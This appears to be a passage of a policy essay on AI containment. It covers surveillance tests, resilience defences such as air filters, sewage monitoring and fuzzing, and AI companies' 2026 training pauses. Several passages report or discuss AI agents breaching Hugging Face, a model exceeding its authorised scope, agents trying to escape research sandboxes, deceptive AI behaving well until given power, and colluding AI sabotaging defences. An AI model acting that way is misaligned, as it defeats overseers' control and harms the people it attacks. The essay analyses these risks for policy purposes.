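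American surveillance after 2001 shows how a state's power can grow faster than society's ability to check it. The government collected phone records in bulk under a secret interpretation of the law, so the public didn't know there was anything to object to. That changed only because an insider, Edward Snowden, broke the law to reveal the programme in 2013. Congress ended it two years later.

The theory has limits as a guide. Nobody can measure the power of a state or a society precisely, so it's easier to tell that a country has left the corridor than that it's about to leave. Society's power depends partly on the state's need for workers and soldiers. If AI reduces that need, people may lose power even if the laws stay the same, and formal checks will matter more.

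### Four tests for a proposal

A control on industrial inputs, such as uranium or chips, affects fewer people than one that watches individuals, and reveals less about them. The people subject to a control also need some way to check on those who run it, or they won't know about abuses. The control should expire unless legislators renew it, so that its supporters have to keep making the case for it. Someone outside the agency that runs the control should hear appeals and be able to overrule the agency.

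Monitoring AI chips in data centres could help contain AI, and so could scanning private computers to find people running a forbidden model. The two controls do very differently on these tests.

| Test | Monitoring AI chips | Scanning private computers |
|---|---|---|
| Does it watch people or inputs? | Inputs, as long as dangerous work needs many chips | People |
| Can the watched check the watchers? | Yes, if companies and rival states can examine the equipment | Hardly, if the list of forbidden files is secret |
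| Does it expire? | Only if the law says so | Only if the law says so, and a software update could extend its scope |
| Who may appeal? | Companies can, if there is an independent tribunal | Individuals can, if anyone tells them why the scan flagged them |

Chip monitoring seems to carry fairly little risk of oppression today, because few private individuals own enough chips for the draft treaty to cover them. The risk would grow if better algorithms forced regulators to keep lowering the limit, because the rule would eventually cover computers in people's homes. Legislators could guard against this by requiring a new law to lower the limit below a set number of chips.

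A chip that a government can switch off remotely gives that government power over every hospital and newspaper that uses one, while a chip that only reports how much computation it has done reveals little about its owner. Independent engineers should be able to examine the design, and it would be safer if no single government could switch the chips off on its own.

The draft treaty does badly on expiry and appeals. It has no end date, and the American and Chinese vetoes could leave a university in a third country with no neutral body to appeal to. ControlAI's proposed tribunal would pass the test on appeals if ordinary researchers could bring cases to it.

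Apple's experience shows how hard scanning is to limit. In August 2021, the company announced that iPhones would check photos against a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud service. Security researchers objected that a government could demand that Apple add other images to the list, and users would have no way to know. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

Scanning for AI models would probably be less accurate than scanning for known photos, because a user can slightly alter a model's parameters until the file no longer matches. A scanner would have to look for suspicious behaviour instead, and would flag more innocent people. Suppose it checks a billion computers, wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 and catches 50 of 100 real offenders. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, and about 1 in 200 of those it flagged would be guilty.

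Those 10,000 people would need a good appeals process, and they might not get one. In 2022, the New York Times reported that Google had flagged a father for photos of his young son that he had taken for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account.

Once a dangerous model is circulating, scanning people's computers probably wouldn't find most of the copies, since the people most determined to misuse the model would keep it on a computer without the scanner. Governments can avoid much of this problem by acting before publication. A rule against publishing such a model restricts a few developers, who have lawyers and can challenge it in court, while a search for copies afterwards would intrude on everyone who owns a computer.

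## Building resilience where spread cannot be stopped

Even after a dangerous model has been copied onto thousands of private computers, a government can still limit the damage it can do. It can help people fix the software that the model might attack and clean the air that an engineered pathogen would travel through. Some people think this resilience should be society's main response to AI, not just a fallback for when containment fails.

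### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet. In their view, it may transform the economy, but over decades, and people can keep control of it without drastic policies. Their analysis leaves out military AI.

"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation policies such as licences and bans on open-weight models. It argues that the knowledge needed to build powerful AI is already widespread, and that governments would have to enforce the limits more harshly as training got cheaper. It also argues that limits make a society brittle. If safety depends on only a few companies having some capability, a single theft of a model's weights can end that safety, and nobody will have prepared. If thousands of products run on the same few models,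 one flaw exposes them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s.

Narayanan and Kapoor also don't expect developers to prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests. A password thief and a marketing department may both ask for a persuasive email, and the model has no access to what they do with it. The two researchers would therefore put the main defences where attacks reach their targets, in email filters, browsers that block fraudulent sites, and staff training. For biological weapons, they would screen orders for dangerous materials and equipment. These defences also work against attackers who don't use AI.

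This is convincing for phishing but less so for a request that has few innocent uses, such as one for instructions on making a particular virus more contagious, because the words alone give a model a lot of information.

Most of the measures they recommend, such as early warning systems and more technical expertise in government, would help however AI develops. But they also want governments to promote competition and open models, and they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course, which is difficult with open-weight models because the models can't be recalled after release.

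### Who adopts AI slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor see slow adoption in medicine and elsewhere, and they expect it to give societies time to adapt. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings around it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects more narrowly that the effects may be gradual only at first. It still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because slowing down is too risky for defenders while their adversaries speed up.

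The journalist Derek Thompson accepts their argument about jobs but thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. In their 2026 reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they concede that attackers don't have to wait for slow organisational adoption. They say their view of misuse rests instead on the balance of offence and defence, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. This matters because slow adoption may favour attackers, since a criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital can take years to approve new security software.

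They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts before anyone has shown harm, restricts people other than the attackers, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They ask whether Thompson's side would go as far as requiring approval for every new model or stopping AI researchers from moving abroad. They are less hostile to testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. They think restrictions can gain only months, since open-weight models are only months behind. But a few months is a long time for someone repairing software, so their own argument supports giving defenders a short head start.

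They are slightly inconsistent about how well prepared societies are. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track". In the reply to Thompson, they call government policy on resilience underwhelming and warn that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also wants to build defences faster, but he takes catastrophe from AI much more seriously. In November 2023 he set out his view, which he called d/acc, in "My techno-optimism", a 10,000-word response to Andreessen's manifesto (Fortune, 2023). The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential (Buterin, quoted in CryptoSlate).

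Defensive acceleration is close to differential technology development, but Buterin also wants defences that don't put one authority in charge. His examples in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) include better vaccine platforms and Starlink, a satellite network that can keep people online when cables fail. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would also be defensive, but about as centralised as a system can be. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reproduces a later essay in which Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt all the wolves. Kokotajlo replies in a comment that societies deal with murder by hunting murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible.

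According to Haig's *Vitalik publishes one-year retrospective on d/acc manifesto*, Buterin restated his position on 5 January 2025 as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He also wants AI's users, deployers and developers to bear legal liability and, for emergencies, a "soft pause" built into industrial hardware that could cut the world's computing power by 90–99%, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025). Having that option would first require control of most of the world's AI chips. So even a leading advocate of decentralised defence would still depend on controlling chips, as the treaties do.

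*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* instead objects that d/acc depends on inventors choosing defensive projects and on their peers admiring them for it. Its author doubts that such a culture would last for centuries if incentives favored other projects.

### Safety as something people supply

*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) is mainly about those incentives. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, treats safety as something a society supplies, like electricity, and asks when a society supplies too little of it.

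Markets supply safety well when a product's dangers are immediate and obvious to buyers. After several crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, rival manufacturers studied what had gone wrong and built safer planes. Markets do badly when the harm is slow, hard to see or borne by other people, as with leaded petrol. AI companies therefore have good commercial reasons to stop a chatbot from insulting its users, but much weaker ones to prepare the world for the harm other people might do with the same technology. Nielsen adds that making AI safer for its users also makes it more attractive to customers, which speeds up its development and can make the neglected dangers arrive sooner.

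He uses "coceleration" to mean advancing safety and capability together, so that safety always keeps up. One way to fund this is a tax on AI set to match the danger it creates. But that danger is much harder to price than the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, which American governments under Obama, Trump and Biden valued at anything from under $10 to over $200.

Nielsen's best practical example is the screening of DNA synthesis orders. Companies in an international consortium do roughly 80% of DNA synthesis and voluntarily check orders against a database of dangerous pathogens. He warns that in 2024 the checks were easy to evade and that a list of dangerous sequences can help an attacker. The SecureDNA project has built a prototype that checks encrypted orders, so customers don't have to reveal their designs. He also warns that defence programmes train people who can misuse what they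 learn. The FBI concluded that an army biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

### Clean air, sewage and vaccines

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, an AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. In a reply that Kokotajlo reproduces, Buterin roughly estimates how much better defences could reduce the spread of airborne diseases. Cleaner indoor air could cut it fourfold, rapid testing, so that infected people know to stay at home, could cut it threefold, and boosting people's immune defences could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut spread by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity, so an eighteenfold cut would be just enough to stop even measles from spreading.

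But the air has to be clean wherever people infect each other. If half of all infections happen in places with clean air, cutting infections there fourfold reduces the total by a factor of only 1.6. The combined cut is then about sevenfold, which would have stopped the original strain of COVID-19 but not measles.

Some evidence supports the fourfold figure. Giorgio Buonanno and colleagues compared more than 10,000 classrooms in the Marche region of Italy during the pandemic. They found that the risk of infection was at least 80% lower in the best-ventilated rooms than in rooms that relied on open windows. But only about 3% of the classrooms had mechanical ventilation, and those schools may have differed in other ways. In a randomised trial in Australian care homes, however, putting air filters in residents' bedrooms didn't significantly reduce respiratory infections overall, perhaps partly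 because the residents also met in shared rooms.

Three portable air filters, enough for an ordinary classroom, cost about $600. If American public schools have three million classrooms, roughly one per teacher, filters for all of them would cost about $1.8 billion, plus replacements and electricity. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, published a standard for controlling airborne infection in 2023, but following it is voluntary.

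Filters work before anyone knows that a new disease exists. Sewage monitoring can reveal an outbreak before many people have seen a doctor. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage, and health officials offered booster vaccines to the city's young children before anyone was known to be paralysed. If infections double every three days, responding two weeks earlier means that about one twenty-fifth as many people have caught the disease when the response begins. But most sewage tests detect only known viruses, so finding an engineered one would take broader genetic sequencing.

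The American monitoring system has cost about $125 million a year, or 37 cents per person. In 2025, the Trump administration proposed cutting that to $25 million. It also cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which are among the fastest to make for a new virus. The cancellations left the United States with less work under way on fast vaccines at the start of 2026, while AI companies were warning about biological misuse. Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, wants to cut that to 100 days. A modelling study estimated that doing so for COVID-19 would have saved about 8 million lives.

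### Finding software flaws first

Defenders have a better record in software. Narayanan and Kapoor point to fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of odd inputs into other software until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have been better than people at finding some kinds of flaw. Anyone can download them, yet they have mostly helped defenders. By May 2025, Google's free fuzzing service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 open-source projects.

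AI can help find and repair software flaws. In August 2025, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for automated systems that do this. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Each task cost about $152 on average.

A simple model shows why progress like this might first help attackers and then defenders. In the model, a program has 100 serious flaws. The defenders search it first and fix everything they find, and then the attackers search it with equally good tools. If each side independently finds a share x of the original flaws, the attackers are left with 100 × x × (1 − x) flaws to use.

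| Share of flaws each side can find | Flaws left for attackers to use |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described this pattern in 2019 in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* Buterin's optimism is mostly about the bottom of the table. He thinks the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favours defenders, and cites a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code as evidence. The trend comes from a survey he had an AI system compile, and it assumes the best security methods, so it doesn't describe ordinary software. Programmers also keep writing new code with new flaws.

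According to Bitcoinist, he puts his hopes in secure hardware, sandboxing and formal verification. Sandboxing isolates a program so that a break-in can't spread, and formal verification proves mathematically that a program does what its designers specified. Formal verification is laborious. Verifying roughly 9,000 lines of code in seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. AI could greatly reduce that work, but people would still have to specify the right behaviour.

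Defenders need to install fixes faster at least as much as they need to get better at finding flaws, because a fix doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. The security company Mandiant found that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit newly disclosed flaws in 2018–19 and five days in 2023. If the number of unpatched organisations halved every 30 days, 23% would still be exposed after 63 days, compared with 89% after five days.

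In 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to a powerful model so they could find flaws in important software. Narayanan and Kapoor call such efforts important but insufficient, because the weakest systems belong to schools, hospitals and small government agencies that often can't make use of these efforts. They want these organisations to have AI-assisted security testing. They also want bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, to cover more than technology companies' products.

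### Who pays

A school that buys air filters mostly protects people who don't work or study there. In 2020, the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1% chance of starting each year, the expected loss is $160 billion a year. Filters that reduced the loss by 2% would save $3.2 billion a year, more than the filters would cost. But each school would get little of that saving, so few schools will buy filters to prevent the next pandemic.

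Paying for resilience is part of a government's job, but governments have often failed to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the many points in American politics where someone can block a policy. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. That may take longer than building the next few generations of AI. Until it happens, the poor record on resilience is an argument for keeping some restrictions.

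### Threats that people survive only once

On the early internet, teenagers could take down major websites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring another difficult transition, but they think societies can learn from attacks and adapt. As with Kurzweil's example of computer viruses, learning this way depends on people surviving the first attacks.

Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that a small group could follow cheaply to do catastrophic harm. Some might be "dominant", meaning that no practical defence would work, such as a recipe for a self-replicating machine that outcompetes natural life. Against a dominant recipe, he thinks the only protection may be to suppress the research that leads to it, or to watch people closely enough to stop them using it. He describes surveillance that protects people without oppressing them as an idea of last resort, and doesn't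 claim to know how to build it.

Resilience can still work against a threat that strikes only once if people build the defence beforehand. But societies usually fund a defence only after the first victims, and sometimes not even then. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would kill everyone, asks in a comment on Kokotajlo's post why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions before chatbots started to encourage them.

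### When the AI is the attacker

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They expect the same outside defences to help, since a rogue AI would have to exploit the same weak software as a criminal. They also argue that organisations won't give an AI important powers until it has behaved well with less important ones.

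Their critics answer that a deceptive AI would behave well until it had those powers. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and say developers have an advantage because they can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect deception. The breach of Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 doesn't fully fit either side's view. The agents attacked an outside company during a test, though no one had trusted them with an important job. But Hugging Face survived, as people who favour resilience would expect.

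A more serious objection is that AI would be building the defences. In the discussion of Buterin's reply, AI researcher Abram Demski points out that if the best AI systems were all working together against humanity, they could sabotage any defence that would stop them. Tom Davidson, another commenter, thinks the sabotage might give them away, because human experts could list the fifty most promising defences themselves and get suspicious if the AI left out a good one. Kokotajlo doubts that would be enough, since people would disagree about whether an omission was sabotage or just a different judgement.

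Buterin's argument holds only if someone other than the rogue AI controls local security, the rogue AI can't simply hack the defences, and people still want to defend themselves. He expects the world's second-strongest AI to help install the filters and sensors, which only works if that AI is trustworthy and not too far behind the strongest. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he distinguishes steady exponential growth from growth that keeps accelerating. If AI capability doubles every year, a defender six months behind always has about 71% of the leader's capability, but if the doubling time shrinks to a month, the same lag leaves the defender with less than 2%.

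## Checking whether restraint holds: the AI companies' pauses of 2026

Hospitals and software developers could build better defences if AI companies gave them more time. Several companies did slow down in 2026, after AI agents accessed systems without permission. These pauses are the best evidence so far on whether developers can hold back for safety and still deliver what their customers want.

A company can announce a pause that changes very little. The announcement is more convincing if the company gives something up, such as an earlier product launch or computing power it could have used elsewhere. Outsiders should be able to check that the work really stopped. The pause should continue after a rival's release, when the company has the most to lose by holding back. The company should also state in advance the conditions for resuming work, or it can restart whenever it wants.

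Alaga and Schuett had already sketched a scheme with most of these features in *Coordinated pausing*. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop some of its work. Its rivals would hear about the discovery and stop related work too, and they would all resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level would require. Until February 2026, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company was committed to pausing development and deployment unilaterally if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

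Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 24 February, replaced that commitment with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and some external review. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who had pushed for the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself. One critic replied in a comment that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

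Both may be right, since employees can sincerely believe in a promise their company is free to rewrite. But Anthropic dropped the pledge under competitive pressure before it ever had to keep it. The argument for dropping it rested on the prospect of being overtaken, not on any particular rival's release. In Anthropic's favour, a pledge it wouldn't have kept would have misled everyone who relied on it, and it was better for them to learn this in February than during an emergency.

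### Employees ask for a way to slow down

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. More signed over the next few days, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

The signatories were worried that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they don't ask anyone to stop. They say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone,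 which resembles Anthropic's reasoning in February. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus that no laboratory could risk slowing down on its own.

The signatories gave up little by signing the letter, but they made it harder for their employers to dismiss the idea as something only outsiders wanted. The government had already shown that it could slow companies down. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. In those cases the companies didn't decide alone when to resume. But the restrictions limited access to finished models, so they didn't stop anyone from training the next ones.

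### OpenAI's two pauses

Less than three weeks after the Axios article, OpenAI announced that it had unilaterally paused some of its work. After the Hugging Face incident in July, it stopped research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer.

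OpenAI described all this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its other reason for caution was Astra, its next flagship model. On 7 August, OpenAI had said Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Meanwhile, smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

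OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company did so after putting new safety and security requirements in place, while still holding back some smaller experiments. OpenAI set the requirements itself and was the one to judge that it had met them. By then it had also confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. AFP reported that the release began on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown, though the company limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

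OpenAI says the pause delayed its research, and estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If the number of chips is fixed, the company can do only 1/1.2, or 83%, as much of that work as before, which over a year is like stopping it for two months. The monitoring may therefore slow OpenAI more than the two-week pause did, although the estimate varies a lot between kinds of work and doesn't cover everything the company does.

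OpenAI stopped again on 20 September. This time, according to the Press Trust of India, it paused all other training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days later, but OpenAI didn't restart in response. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and it repaired the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that work resumed on 1 October.

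All of this was hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI announced the October restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups hadn't verified the fixes. Still, OpenAI let in reviewers who were free to publish unwelcome findings, which is more than it had done to support its August restart.

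*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published three days before the October restart, at least proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a complete argument backed by evidence, like those for aircraft and nuclear plants. But OpenAI calls full safety cases aspirational and is still working on the framework, so outsiders can't yet hold it to that standard.

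OpenAI's most expensive decision may have been to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up the launch just after a competitor had released a new model. But it had a commercial reason to hold the model back as well as a safety reason, because customers don't want software that exceeds its instructions.

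### Anthropic's August pauses and Amodei's first essay

Anthropic also stopped some of its work. In a 31 August post titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. This looks a little like the scheme in which one developer's discovery leads another to stop related work. But Anthropic had had similar incidents of its own, so it might have paused regardless of what happened at OpenAI.

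In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation, with two leading companies holding back, to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when drivers have to slow down and may not overtake. He conceded that the analogy was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Drivers lose nothing by slowing down if they trust the others to obey the flag, but an AI company had no assurance that its rivals would slow down too.

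On 12 September, Amodei proposed a way to provide some. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now he thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

- AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
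- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. The evaluators could still be the most important of the three steps, because without them nobody can tell whether a company is keeping to the other two. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

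Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei and promised to match his commitment on evaluators, ANI reported. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported on 15 September, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example supports the view that companies can hold back without an agreement. Relying on this would require each company to recognise the right moment, which is a lot to expect of one that is losing customers to a rival.

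### The accord and the dialogue

After President Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on advanced AI. Neither country agreed to limit its AI development. The channel might still prevent a misunderstanding, and the talks could prepare for the kind of treaty that MIRI's researchers have drafted. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November.

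On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could still make later pauses easier to verify if the company lets it see enough and publish its findings.

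### Six weeks at Anthropic

Outside evaluators had begun working inside Anthropic by 30 November, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei (2026) still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", but he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The company moved it from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights. He said no incident had prompted this. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the delay will be longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

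Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company reassigned more than 100 employees to alignment and security and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that these steps are experiments, not permanent commitments.

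Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days instead of 14. The gap gives a rough idea of how much competition limits what Anthropic will do alone, since it wants a wait four to six times as long if its rivals have to wait too. He would also let regulators block models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety, though he doesn't propose specific levels.

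Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* made the harshest criticism, calling the delay "a pause you cannot see". Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and the company alone decides when it has done enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The 14-day rule exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. That is a real weakness, because safety and capabilities research overlap.

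But the same article contains the best evidence that the delay happened. Anthropic had already told investors about it in a filing of 26 October, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks being sued. *Same Song, New Ticker* also takes the rise in Anthropic's shares on the day the essay came out as a sign that investors didn't see the six-week delay as a cost. This evidence is weaker, because investors had known about the delay for a month and, as the article acknowledges, the shares were also joining a major index that day.

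Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It looks smaller next to METR's finding, a few weeks earlier, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. A company moving at twice its old speed would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it used to, even if it stopped completely for six weeks. By METR's estimate, a slowdown would have to roughly halve Anthropic's speed to return it to its 2025 pace. The estimate doesn't show that the pacing failed, since Anthropic might have moved faster still without it.

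### How the pauses compare

| Pause | Cost to the company | Outside check | While rivals released models | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Research delays, extra computing | Little beyond its own account | Too short to tell | Its own new security requirements |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days of frontier work | Reviewers hadn't verified the fixes | Held | Repairs and tests that it judged itself |
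| GPT-6.1 Astra | A product launch | None reported | Held, at least at first | None reported |
| Anthropic, August | Some research time | Little beyond its own account | Too short to tell | None reported |
| Anthropic, from November | At least six weeks on its next model | Investor filing, possibly its evaluators | Too early to tell | A higher safety standard that it judges itself |

The pauses do best on cost and worst on outside checks. No company let anyone else decide when it could resume.

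The pauses still give a lot of support to people who think restraint is possible. In July, the common view was that no company could risk slowing down alone, yet by the end of November both OpenAI and Anthropic had done so several times. OpenAI maintained its September pause through a competitor's launch. Anthropic delayed a model in the weeks around the largest share offering on record, when it had strong reason to look fast. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei says the company had also held back Mythos from February to June and probably given up much of a lead of several months. Customers kept their existing products and got new ones.

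The fear that China would overtake the United States may also be exaggerated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If American companies released less, Chinese companies would have less to copy. This analysis suggests that a slowdown would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If so, Anthropic's argument in February was weaker when applied to Chinese rivals than to American ones.

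The other reading is that restraint in 2026 was brief and that the companies judged it themselves. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days, not counting the runs it held back for longer. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but Anthropic's delay would have to be almost nine times as long to last one year. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the best practices Anthropic is trying to spread "woefully inadequate". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

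The second reading seems more accurate about how long restraint would last, although the first is right that companies can act alone. Most of the pauses gave engineers time to repair something specific, such as the isolation of a research environment. Companies need those repairs anyway and can finish them in weeks. The pauses therefore tested whether companies could contain a system more than whether they could contain a technology. They are also weak evidence of whether a company would stop for a year because it didn't yet know how to make its next model safe. Customers lost little because the pauses were short, but a longer one would deprive them of models they were expecting.

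Anthropic could provide a better test in January, when its evaluators may be able to see what standard the company set for its next model and whether it met that standard before training began. If Anthropic lets them publish their findings, outsiders will for the first time have evidence beyond the company's word that it waited until it was ready.
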